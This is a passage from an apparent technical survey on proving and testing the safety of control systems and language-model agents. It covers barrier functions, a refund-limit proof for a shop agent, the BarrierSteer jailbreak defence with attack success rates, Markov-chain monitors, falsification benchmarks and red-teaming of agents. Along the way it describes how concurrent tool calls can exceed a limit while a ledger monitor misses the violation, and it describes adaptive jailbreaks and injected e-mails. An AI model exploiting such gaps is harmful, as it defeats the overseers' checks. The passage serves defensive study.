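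Alavi and colleagues note that every safe system has a barrier certificate. Finding one can be hard, though, and tools typically search only a limited family of functions, such as polynomials. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) warns that a failed search does not show that the system is unsafe.

A barrier certificate checks a system whose behaviour is already fixed. A control barrier function helps an engineer to choose the behaviour, and Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. The sign is reversed, so that $h(s) \ge 0$ marks the safe states. Suppose the state changes at the rate $f(s) + g(s)u$, where $u$ is the control. Then $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every state,

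$$\sup_{u}\; \nabla h(s)^\top \big(f(s) + g(s)u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(s)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a continuous, strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is the fastest rate at which any permitted control can raise $h$. The condition means that some control always keeps $h$ from falling too fast, and that the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the boundary.

If a controller sets the tank's net inflow $u$ directly, one can take $h = 12 - \ell$ and $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$. The condition becomes $u \le 0.5(12-\ell)$. At 10 metres the controller may add 1 metre a minute, at 11.8 metres only 0.1, and at 12 metres nothing. A safety filter lets the ordinary controller propose an inflow and, if the proposal breaks the condition, substitutes the nearest inflow that satisfies it. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) writes this filter as a small optimisation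 problem:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(s)^\top \big(f(s) + g(s)u\big) \ge -\alpha h(s).$$

If the system starts in a safe state and the equations describe it correctly, it stays safe whatever the ordinary controller proposes.

### Proving the refund limit

The shop can protect its refund limit in the same way, by building the limit into the payment tool. Let $r$ be the total the tool has refunded to a customer in the current run. When the agent requests a refund of $a$ dollars, the tool pays only if $a$ is positive and $r + a \le 500$, or if the supervisor has already lifted the limit for that customer.

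The condition to prove is "$r \le 500$, or the supervisor has approved". At the start $r = 0$, so it is true. Now suppose it is true and the model outputs anything at all:

- If the output contains no refund request, or the tool refuses the request, $r$ does not change.
- If the tool pays without an approval, the new total is $r + a$, which the tool has just checked is at most 500.
- If the supervisor has approved, the condition is true whatever the total is, and it stays true because nothing can undo a past approval.

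The condition is therefore true after every step of every run. The model's output is the input $w$ in the notation above, and the proof covers all $w$, so it would also hold for a different model or for one that an attacker controlled completely.

The proof relies on three facts about the shop's software: every refund goes through this tool, only the supervisor can record an approval, and the tool handles one request at a time. It also needs the check that $a$ is positive, because a "refund" of −300 dollars would lower the recorded total and allow larger payouts later. The proof does not cover whether a refund is deserved, so the agent can still pay 499 dollars to a customer who is owed nothing.

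### Breaking the proof and repairing it

Many agents can send several tool calls at once. Suppose the tool has already refunded 300 dollars and two requests for 150 dollars arrive together. The original tool compares each request with the amount paid so far. The repaired tool, described below, also counts refunds that it has accepted but not yet paid.

| Step | Original tool | Repaired tool |
|---|---|---|
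| Before the requests | Paid 300 | Paid 300, pending 0 |
| Check of the first request | 300 + 150 = 450, accepted | 300 + 0 + 150 = 450, accepted, pending 150 |
| Check of the second request | 300 + 150 = 450, accepted | 300 + 150 + 150 = 600, refused |
| First payment | Paid 450 | Paid 450, pending 0 |
| Second payment | Paid 600 | None |

The original tool pays 600 dollars without approval. If each request also writes back the total it calculated, the ledger will show 450 dollars, and a monitor that reads the ledger will miss the violation.

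The proof's logic was sound, but it wrongly described the tool as performing the check and the payment in one step. When they are separate steps, the system can be in a state where $r = 300$ and two requests have already passed the check. The condition $r \le 500$ is true in that state but false after both payments, so it is no longer an inductive invariant. Lamport's buffer program has the same problem.

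To repair the proof, let $q$ be the total of pending refunds. The tool accepts a request without approval only if $r + q + a \le 500$, and it adds $a$ to $q$ in the same indivisible step, for example within a database transaction. The stronger condition is

$$q \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad r + q \le 500.$$

The check ensures that accepting a request preserves this condition. Making a payment moves $a$ from $q$ to $r$ and leaves the sum unchanged. Cancelling a refund lowers $q$ and therefore the sum. Since $q$ is never negative, $r$ never exceeds 500. The tool may cancel a pending refund only when the payment provider confirms that the payment failed, because a payment that timed out may still have gone through.

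The deletion rule can be proved in a similar way if the deletion tool checks for approval to delete that particular record. The record rule seems harder to prove, since no program can recognise every paraphrase of a customer's data. The shop can avoid that problem by tying each run to one customer, so that the database tool returns only that customer's record and the e-mail tool sends only to the address stored in it. If the agent also keeps no memory of earlier runs, it never has another customer's data to leak, however it words its e-mails. The e-mail restriction also prevents the agent from forwarding a case to technical support.

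Control engineers place language models in a similar position. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a model occasionally adjusts goals or settings while a fast, certified controller keeps the physical process stable. Their argument for stability assumes a bound on how wrong the model's settings are likely to be. Du and Chan call the argument a design template rather than a theorem, and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The refund proof needs no such bound because the tool checks the quantity that the invariant limits.

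Papers on agents also use the word "guarantee" for something weaker than a proof. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single check can cover a user's intent, the state of the world and the physical execution of a plan, because the necessary information arrives at different times. They propose three layers of checks and define a guarantee as a bound on probability. If each layer fails with probability at most 1%, the whole system fails with probability at most 3%. Using this bound requires estimating each layer's failure probability, which they list as an open problem when the runs are not independent.

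### Why the same question about the model is nearly empty

Almost any tool call remains possible under ordinary sampling because of the way a model turns the score $z_i$ of each token $i$ into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

An exponential is never zero, so every model can produce every text up to the length limit, including a request for an excessive refund. (A computer may round very small probabilities to zero, though no one designs a safeguard around that.)

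In practice, operators often truncate the distribution. Top-$k$ sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step, and top-$p$ sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Some tool calls then become unreachable, but proving this for a particular call would mean examining too many texts. If two tokens survive at each of 100 steps, there are $2^{100}$ possible outputs, or about $10^{30}$, for a single customer message. Which tokens survive depends on all the preceding text, so an analyst can't treat two runs as equivalent just because they have reached the same point in the task. Always choosing the most probable token leaves one output per input, but the customers' messages and e-mails are too varied to enumerate. The method BOA searches only runs above a chosen probability, so its result covers only those runs.

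Software can also remove forbidden calls from the model's options during generation. Bensalem and colleagues describe one such system, Agent-C, which uses a solver for logical constraints to enforce rules about the order of actions. It followed these rules without exception on retail and airline benchmarks. Here too, the assurance comes from the solver and does not depend on which model is used.

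### Barrier functions inside a model

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) have tried to apply barrier functions to the model itself, using its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a token. For their method, BarrierSteer, they first collect hidden states from answers that people or classifiers have labelled safe or unsafe. They count every token position in an unsafe answer as unsafe, because the labels don't show where the harm occurs. They then train small neural networks $b_k$ so that all of them output at least zero for safe states and at least one outputs a negative value for unsafe states. If the combined barrier condition fails during generation, BarrierSteer uses a formula to shift the hidden state by the smallest amount that satisfies the condition.

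The formula requires an equation for how the hidden state changes, and no convenient one exists. Tran and colleagues use the difference between the hidden states of successive tokens as a local approximation and treat the shift as a control they can choose freely. Under these assumptions, they prove that a state inside the learned safe set stays there locally and that a state outside the set moves towards it.

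The test covered four open models and used 80 harmful requests held out of the training set. It included nine known attacks that had also supplied the training data. It also included an adaptive attack, not used in training, which optimises its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Known attacks, undefended | Known attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
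|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

These attack success rates show that the defence is useful, but a proof of safety would have covered the adaptive attack as well. On Qwen2-1.5B, the strongest steering setting reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 2.7%, but the model refused 77% of the prompts in a test of excessive refusal, up from 28% without steering, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%. Even the standard setting roughly halved the model's score on school mathematics problems, from 24.9% to 13.0%.

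The theorem does not extend to the generated text, for three reasons. The networks $b_k$ learned what "unsafe" means from examples and can be wrong about a new case. The equation for the hidden state is an approximation. Even if the hidden state stayed where it should, the model would still give every token a positive probability, so the forbidden call would remain reachable. Tran and colleagues write that their guarantees apply to hidden states "rather than providing strict worst-case guarantees for generated text".

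Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, address a narrower weakness. An ordinary control barrier function lets the state come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error can push it across. They define $h$ as a toxicity threshold minus the toxicity score of the last token, and add a penalty, called a barrier Lyapunov function, that grows without limit as $h$ falls towards a chosen margin $\varepsilon$. One version is

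$$V(h) = \log\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon}.$$

Their filter adjusts the first token's internal representation to keep this penalty finite. They prove that $h$ never falls below the lower of its starting value and a target level, both of which are above $\varepsilon$. The proof treats the model's layers as continuous time and assumes that the toxicity score is smooth and that the adjustment can be any size. It holds only while the state stays in a region where the first token can still influence the last token's score.

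The test used a model with two tokens and one attention head, small enough to check these assumptions. Across 150 trials with the new filter, no run crossed the toxicity threshold, and the median closest approach to it was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for an ordinary barrier filter. But two of the 150 trials (1.3%) breached the margin that the theorem protects. Singh and colleagues suggest this happened because the program uses short time steps, while the theorem assumes continuous adjustment. The new filter also needed about 56 times as much control effort as the ordinary one. When an adversary disturbed the control by up to 0.2, 65% of runs with the new filter crossed the toxicity threshold, compared with 78% with the ordinary filter. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed models, which have separate layers and random sampling that the paper's equations leave out.

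### Markov chains fitted to agent runs

Another approach replaces the agent with a model small enough to analyse completely. A Markov chain has a finite list of states and a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one, which depends only on the current state. Suppose a simplified version of the shop's agent is either working or planning a deletion that nobody has approved. From "working" it moves to "planning" with probability 10% and otherwise finishes. From "planning" it deletes the record without approval with probability 2%, returns to work with probability 50%, and otherwise finishes. If $v_W$ and $v_P$ are the probabilities of an eventual violation from the two states, then

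$$v_W = 0.10\,v_P, \qquad v_P = 0.02 + 0.50\,v_W,$$

which gives $v_W \approx 0.21\%$. For a larger chain, put the probabilities of moving between unfinished states in a matrix $Q$ and the probabilities of an immediate violation in a vector $c$. The answer is then $v = (I-Q)^{-1}c$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The calculation is exact, provided that the agent really behaves like the chain.

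Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, build such chains from recorded runs. An expert chooses a few true-or-false conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of answers becomes a state. ProbGuard counts the moves between states and estimates each probability as

$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of observed moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ is the number of all moves from $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of moves from $i$ that the expert considers possible. The added 1, known as Laplace smoothing, prevents a possible move from getting probability zero just because nobody has seen it. While the agent runs, ProbGuard calculates the chance that it will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if that chance is below a threshold.

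Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task. With a threshold of 0.9, the results depended heavily on the kind of intervention:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent and let it plan again | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The estimates were good enough to prevent many violations, although stopping the agent also prevented most of the useful work. ProbGuard was less precise on a driving system that contained no language model. Its false alarm rate on safe runs was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5, and 100% at 0.7.

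*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds checks on whether a chain fits the runs. Its program, TraceToChain, automatically groups similar steps into states and ends every run in either success or failure. One test compares the predicted and observed times to success. Another checks whether the state before the current one helps to predict the next, which would contradict the Markov assumption. The second test is needed because the timing test rejected none of 15 artificial collections of runs with such a memory, while the memory test rejected all of them. In the main experiment, the researchers fitted chains to 200 runs from each of seven sources and compared them with 200 further runs. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was never off by more than 0.053. However, all seven sources were Markov chains, and the paper states that the result doesn't prove that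 real agents behave like Markov chains.

A chain learned from data can't prove that a violation is unreachable, because the data may not include a violation that is possible. In 30 runs of the shop's example, the simplified agent would plan an unapproved deletion about three times, and the chance that none of the three plans leads to a violation is about 94%. Suppose two of them return to work and one finishes. Without smoothing, the fitted chain gives a violation probability of zero, and a program that analyses the chain would correctly report that the chain cannot reach the unsafe set. With smoothing, the chance of a violation from "planning" becomes $(0+1)/(3+3)$, or 17%, and the overall estimate is 2.1%, ten times the true value. The same runs therefore give an estimate of zero or 2.1%, depending on whether the analyst adds one to each count.

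More runs reduce this error slowly. Wang and colleagues calculate that the household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs each to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The driving chains would need 185 to 1,016 runs, but this gives a weaker assurance that covers only the monitored property. An error of 0.1 is a thousand times larger than a violation probability of 1 in 10,000.

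More runs cannot correct a poor choice of states. Two runs may both be in the state "planning a refund" when only one of them has just read an e-mail with an attacker's instructions. The chain assigns both runs the same probabilities for what happens next, but the model's next token depends on the whole text, including that e-mail. Adding the full text to the state would make the Markov assumption true, but almost no state would then occur twice, so the probabilities could not be estimated from counts. The fitted probabilities also depend on which tasks and users the recorded runs included, so they no longer hold when an attacker behaves differently. In the refund proof, by contrast, the possible moves come from the payment tool's code, which anyone can read.

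## Falsification: searching for a violation in cyber-physical systems

Cars and aircraft are often too complicated for a proof like the one for the refund limit, but engineers can simulate them and look for a run that breaks the specification. This search is called falsification. It treats the system as a black box, so engineers only have to choose an input, simulate the system and check the run. Some models take hours to simulate once, so a good method needs few simulations. To do better than guessing, it has to use how close each safe run came to a violation to choose the next input.

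### Signal temporal logic and robustness values

Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, applies temporal operators to quantities that vary continuously, such as speed, and limits each operator to an interval of time. For example, $\mathrm{G}_{[0,20]}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true throughout the first 20 seconds. An atom has the form $h(\mathbf{x}(t)) \ge 0$, where $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the system's output at time $t$. For the rule "speed is at most 120", $h$ is 120 minus the speed.

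A few rules define the robustness value $\rho$, which is positive for a run that satisfies the formula and negative for one that breaks it:

| Formula | Robustness value at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| $h(\mathbf{x}(t)) \ge 0$ | $h(\mathbf{x}(t))$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ (not) | $-\rho(\varphi,t)$ |
| $\varphi \land \psi$ (and) | $\min(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t))$ |
| $\mathrm{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ (always) | $\inf_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,t')$ |
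| $\mathrm{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ (eventually) | $\sup_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,t')$ |

The infimum is in effect the smallest value in the interval, and the supremum is the largest. "And" takes the minimum because violating either condition violates the conjunction. "Always" works like an "and" over every moment, so its value is the value at the worst moment. "Eventually" requires the condition to hold at only one moment, so its value is the value at the best moment.

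The rules also work for nested operators. One benchmark simulates five cars driving in a line and requires

$$\mathrm{G}_{[0,70]}\,\mathrm{F}_{[0,30]}\,(\text{gap} \ge 15),$$

where the gap is the distance between the last two cars. From every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap must reach 15 within the next 30 seconds. The supremum finds the widest gap in each 30-second window, and the infimum then picks the worst window. If the gap in that window never exceeds 12, the robustness value is $-3$, however wide the gap grows at other times.

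### A car that must not exceed 120

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through a standard example, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car starts at rest and runs for 50 seconds. The inputs are the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. The rule is $\mathrm{G}_{[0,20]}(\text{speed} \le 120)$, so the robustness value is

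$$\rho = \inf_{t\in[0,20]}\big(120-\text{speed}(t)\big) = 120 - \sup_{t\in[0,20]}\text{speed}(t).$$

A computer can't search over every possible pedal movement, so the tester describes the throttle by its value at seven evenly spaced times and the brake by its value at three, and the simulator interpolates between them. Each test is a list of ten numbers. With the brake at zero and full throttle at the first three points only, the highest speed within the 20 seconds is 119.6, which gives a robustness value of about $+0.4$. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, when the rule no longer applies. With full throttle at all seven points, the speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, so the robustness value is about $-0.2$ and this input is a counterexample.

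Testing has now become a minimisation problem. If $u$ is the input and $\mathbf{x}_u$ the run it produces, the task is to find

$$\min_u\; \rho(\varphi, \mathbf{x}_u, 0),$$

and the search can stop as soon as it finds a value below zero. An optimiser can use the near miss at $+0.4$ as a starting point, whereas a yes-or-no monitor would treat it like a run in which the car never moved.

An average over time would hide the violation. The two inputs are identical for the first 16.7 seconds, and a rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the car averages about 44 below the limit in both runs. The average margin is this large even in the run that breaks the rule because the car spends most of the 20 seconds accelerating from rest.

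Robustness values can still guide a search badly. Suppose a rule limits the car's speed to 120 and its engine speed to 4,750 revolutions per minute, and a run reaches 70 and 4,650. The margins are 50 and 100. Robustness is the smaller margin, so it depends on the car's speed, although the engine is much closer to its limit in relative terms. One can rescale the margins, but Corso and colleagues note in their survey that this requires knowing the range of each quantity. Discrete quantities cause a different problem, because the robustness of a rule about which gear the car is in stays on fixed levels, such as 0.5, and most changes to the input leave it unchanged.

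The natural robustness value for the shop's refund limit is 500 minus the largest total refunded to any one customer without approval. The record rule has no such value, which makes violations by language model agents harder to search for.

### Ways to search

The simplest method draws inputs at random, without using earlier results to choose them. It works well when violations are common. For example, random search needed an average of 7.6 simulations to find a violation of a rule limiting engine speed for the first ten seconds. Very few inputs violate the separate speed-limit rule, because even full throttle exceeds that limit by only 0.2.

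Simulated annealing makes random changes to the current input. It always accepts a change that lowers the robustness value, and it accepts one that raises the value by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where a larger $\beta$ makes acceptance less likely. Accepting some increases helps the search escape from an input that has lower robustness than its neighbours but is still safe.

Bayesian optimisation uses the earlier results more fully. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the robustness value of untried inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then simulates the most promising input, for example the one with the largest expected improvement, and updates the model. This suits slow simulations, but Gaussian processes scale poorly to many input variables and many samples. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) point out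 in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* that performance can also drop sharply on complicated specifications, because the robustness value may not vary as smoothly as the model assumes.

Other tools replace the Gaussian process with a different fast approximation of the system. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) use a decision tree or a neural network. In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, Peltomäki and Porres (2025) train one network to predict robustness values and a second to generate inputs for which the first predicts a value near zero. FReaK fits a linear approximation, computes its reachable set, and uses a solver to pick the least robust run in that set. Any tool that uses an approximation has to simulate the proposed input on the original model, because the predicted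 violation may not be real.

The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over inputs instead of a model of the system. It samples a batch of inputs, selects those with the lowest robustness values (typically the lowest 1% to 20%), fits the distribution to them, and samples again. Statisticians also use it to choose a sampling distribution for estimating the probabilities of rare events.

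Tree search builds the input step by step, whereas all the methods above choose the whole input before the simulation starts. Many continuations can share one beginning. Each round of Monte Carlo tree search follows a promising branch to its end, adds a new disturbance there, and simulates the rest of the run. It then uses the result to update the scores along the branch. Tree search helps on long runs, where the number of possible complete inputs is enormous. Most tree methods need a simulator that can return to an earlier state or replay a run exactly.

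### Adaptive stress testing

A search that only minimises robustness may return a violation that would almost never happen. If a test can make every other driver behave as badly as possible, it will certainly produce a crash, but the engineers will learn little about their car. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. At each step $t$ the search chooses a disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$ and receives the reward

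$$R(s_t,x_t)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s_t \text{ is a failure,}\\ -\lambda & \text{if time has run out without a failure,}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of that disturbance and $\lambda$ is a penalty. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the one with the highest total reward is the most probable. Tree search or reinforcement learning can then look for it.

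For example, *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulates a car turning left across traffic. In each time step, another driver behaves normally with probability 0.976 and speeds up sharply with probability 0.001. Suppose one crash takes ten steps and needs a single sharp acceleration, while another of the same length needs three.

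| Run of ten steps | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crash after one sharp acceleration | about $8 \times 10^{-4}$ | $-7.1$ |
| Crash after three sharp accelerations | about $8 \times 10^{-10}$ | $-20.9$ |
| No disturbance and no crash | about 0.78 | $-0.2-\lambda$ |

Both crashes are counterexamples, but the first is about a million times more likely and has a much higher reward. The last row shows why the penalty matters. If $\lambda$ were below about 6.9, an ordinary run without a crash would have the highest reward.

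The "most likely" failure depends on the assumed probabilities, which Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer chose by hand because they had no driving data. They also point out that adaptive stress testing doesn't necessarily explore the range of possible failures. Their own method estimates the probability of a crash from each state and uses these estimates to generate many different crashes. It found more of them than the methods they compared it with.

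### How ARCH-COMP compares the tools

ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition for verification tools, has a separate category for falsification. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules. Each tool gets ten runs per specification, because most of the methods involve chance, and at most 1,500 simulations per run. The falsification rate is the number of runs, out of ten, in which the tool found a violation. The report also gives the mean and median number of simulations needed. The organisers then try to confirm the violations by simulating the submitted inputs themselves.

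The mean number of simulations covers only the runs that found a violation, so it can mislead on its own. On one artificial benchmark in 2026, one tool averaged 8 simulations but found a violation in only one run out of ten, while another averaged 204 and found one in eight of its ten runs. It is therefore better to compare falsification rates first.

For the previous edition, Khandait (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, reports these results on the car's speed limit:

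| Tool and method | Runs with a violation | Mean simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random search | 0 of 10 | – |
| ATheNA, simulated annealing with hand-written hints | 0 of 10 | – |
| ConBO-LS, Bayesian optimisation | 0 of 10 | – |
| ForeSee, tree search over the formula | 5 of 10 | 406.2 |
| FalCAuN, automata learning | 10 of 10 | 448.0 |
| FReaK, linear approximation | 10 of 10 | 4.8 |

ATheNA's failure is surprising because its hints for this rule steer it toward raising the lowest throttle value and reducing the highest brake value. Apparently that was not enough to reach the extreme inputs that cause violations. FalCAuN tries only throttle settings of 0, 50 and 100 and brake settings of 0 and 325, so full throttle without braking is one of its few options.

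No method is best for every requirement. On a rule about staying in second gear after shifting into it, random search needed 4.1 simulations to find a violation and ATheNA needed 32.5. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner for 2026 because no tool had a clear advantage over all the others. They also note that some tools need time-consuming tuning for each experiment.

### A language model as the search engine

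A person who knows what a throttle does would try full throttle first. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested whether a language model could supply such knowledge. Their tool, LLM-Falsifier, gives the model the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent tests with their robustness values. For each test, it also includes a few output values and the critical time, the moment that determined the robustness value. The model proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and the cycle repeats until a violation occurs or the tool has used 100 simulations.

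With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of 21 ARCH-COMP specifications, including two ties. The ranking compared falsification rates first and mean simulations second, and the competitors were the tools from the 2025 edition. On six specifications the very first simulation broke the rule in all ten runs. Here are some of the wins and losses:

| Specification | Best 2025 tool | LLM-Falsifier | Random search |
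|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed limit | 10 of 10, mean 4.8 | 10 of 10, mean 1.0 | 0 of 10 |
| Minimum distance between five cars | 10 of 10, mean 110.5 | 10 of 10, mean 9.0 | 7 of 10, mean 338.1 |
| Staying in fourth gear after a shift | 10 of 10, mean 2.4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10, mean 932.0 |
| Magnet position under a neural controller | 10 of 10, mean 2.0 | 1 of 10, 97 simulations | 10 of 10, mean 38.6 |
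| Steam condenser pressure | 10 of 10, mean 45.1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The limit of 100 simulations explains little of this. On five of the seven specifications that LLM-Falsifier lost, it succeeded at most once in ten runs, while FReaK needed fewer than 50 simulations on average. Gear rules give the flat robustness values described above, and the names of the magnet and condenser inputs suggest no obvious way to cause a violation. The language model did worse than random search on the magnet rule.

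To find out which information helped, the researchers repeated the tests with the smaller gpt-5-nano and four versions of the prompt, each adding to the one before. The second rule below limits the car's speed in the first eight seconds if its engine speed stays low. The third is about the gaps between the five cars.

| Prompt | Speed limit | Speed limit at low engine speed | Gaps between cars |
|---|---|---|---|
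| Numbers only | 9 of 10, mean 25.2 | 5 of 10, mean 60.2 | 10 of 10, mean 12.0 |
| Plus the formula and names | 10 of 10, mean 1.4 | 9 of 10, mean 50.7 | 5 of 10, mean 59.0 |
| Plus output values | 10 of 10, mean 1.4 | 10 of 10, mean 14.2 | 4 of 10, mean 49.5 |
| Plus the critical time | 10 of 10, mean 1.2 | 10 of 10, mean 9.3 | 7 of 10, mean 29.0 |

Names and formulas made the speed limit almost trivial to violate. For the second rule, feedback from earlier runs mattered more, and for the third, the extra context made the search worse. Not all the first-try successes come from understanding the system. On a second magnet rule, gpt-5-nano violated the specification on its first attempt in every run, even with the numbers-only prompt, while random search failed in all ten runs. The model probably proposes simple inputs, such as the same value at every point, which random sampling almost never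 produces.

A second tool shows a similar pattern. GLLMPro, which entered the 2026 competition with GPT-5, broke the speed limit with one simulation in every run. On the fourth-gear rule it averaged 161 simulations, compared with 47.9 for random search. (These tests used abrupt pedal changes, so the numbers aren't comparable with the table above.)

Running fewer simulations doesn't necessarily save time or money. On the transmission benchmark, each cycle with gpt-5-mini took 82 seconds on average, so the method makes most sense for models that are slow or expensive to simulate.

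### What a failed search shows

Peltomäki and Porres describe falsification as sound but not complete. Any violation it finds is real, at least in the simulator, but it can miss others. In 2025, FReaK found a violation of the steam condenser's rule in all ten of its runs. FReaK didn't take part in 2026, and no tool that reported results for the condenser that year found a violation, so someone who read only the 2026 report might conclude that the controller was safe. Random search, ATheNA and ConBO-LS also ran up to 45,000 simulations on the car's speed limit in 2025 without finding that full throttle breaks it.

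A search also doesn't measure how likely a violation is, whether or not it finds one. In the speed limit test, every simulation that LLM-Falsifier ran broke the limit, while none of the 15,000 random ones did. Neither rate estimates how often the car would break the limit on the road, because that depends on how often drivers hold the throttle down for 20 seconds from a standstill, which neither method takes into account.

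To conclude from a failed search that no violation exists, one needs a coverage argument. Suppose that moving an input by a distance of 1 can't change the robustness value by more than $L$, and that every possible input lies within a distance $r$ of one that the search has tested. If every tested input has a robustness value above $Lr$, there is no violation. Corso and colleagues describe the smallest such $r$ as the dispersion of the tests,

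$$r = \max_{x}\,\min_i\, d(x,x_i),$$

where $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are the tested inputs and $d$ is the distance between two inputs.

This argument is rarely practical. If each of the car's ten numbers can take only two values, testing every combination takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ simulations, which is most of what the competition allows. With ten values each, it would take ten billion. The bound $L$ is also usually unknown for a black box, and none may exist if a tiny change in the throttle can cause a gear shift. Without $L$, testers can still measure how evenly their tests fill the space of inputs, but a violation may lie between two tests.

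Statistical versions of the argument also need care. The tool Part-X divides the input space into regions, fits a Gaussian process in each, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the share of the space that breaks the rule. For the minimum distance between the five cars, Part-X found violations in nine of ten runs, yet its upper bound on that share was zero. Random search found a violation about once per 1,000 simulations, so the true share is probably near 0.1%. Khandait and colleagues publish these bounds but do not analyse them in depth.

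Even full coverage would apply only to the kinds of input the tester allowed. For example, one transmission rule requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When the pedals moved smoothly between the chosen points, random search found a violation in only one of ten runs, after 923 simulations. When the pedals could change abruptly every five seconds, it found a violation in every run, after about 20 simulations on average.

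## Adversarial search for violations by language model agents

Falsification needs inputs the tester can vary, a simulator that runs the system, and a numerical measure of how close each run came to a violation. For a language model agent, testers have to replace all three.

| | Simulated car | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Throttle and brake positions | User messages, documents, tool results, and faults such as a payment that times out |
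| Simulator | Equations for the engine and gears | A sandbox with working copies of the database, e-mail and payment services |
| Repeating an input | Gives the same run | Can give a different run, because the model samples its tokens |
| Guidance for the search | Robustness value | For most rules, only whether a violation occurred |

Text is hard to search because there is no midpoint between two e-mails, and changing one word can matter more than rewriting a page. Most searches therefore use a second language model to write the inputs, much as Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model to choose pedal positions.

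The sandbox has to return to the same starting state before every run, or one test's refunds will count towards the next test's total. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, built such sandboxes for their testing system, VERA. Each one runs the agent alongside real software for e-mail, code hosting, payments, messaging and web search, and a recorded script recreates the starting state. A gateway between the agent and its tools stores both the true result of each call and the version the agent received, so the tester can insert hostile text into a result and still know what actually happened.

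A model can behave differently on the same input even after the sandbox is reset. If an input causes a violation half the time, a search that tries each input once has a 50% chance of missing it.

### Graded signals for yes-or-no violations

The record rule has only a yes-or-no check and no robustness value, so if 100 attempts all end without a leak, the search has no basis for ranking them.

One substitute is to count the steps that the agent completed towards the forbidden state. In *T-MAP* (2026), a language model judge assigns each run to one of four levels:

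- Level 0: the agent refuses and calls no tools.
- Level 1: it calls tools, but the calls fail with errors.
- Level 2: it completes part of the harmful task.
- Level 3: it completes the harmful task.

The search keeps the prompts that reach the highest levels. A language model rewrites them using an analysis of earlier runs and a record of which tool calls tend to succeed after which others. Against an agent based on GPT-5-mini, 57.8% of the final prompts reached level 3, compared with 32.5% for a simpler evolutionary search that did not analyse the runs. The agent refused 23.1% of the simpler search's prompts, so the remaining 44.4% ended at level 1 or 2. A test that counted only refusals would have recorded those prompts as successful attacks.

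Intermediate steps can also be a misleading signal. A leak requires looking up a customer's record, but the shop's agent does this in nearly every legitimate run, so a lookup is little evidence that a leak will follow. The probability that a partial run will end in a violation would be a better signal, but it is much harder to obtain, so many searches use a judge's score of the unfinished run instead.

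### How a search exploits its judge

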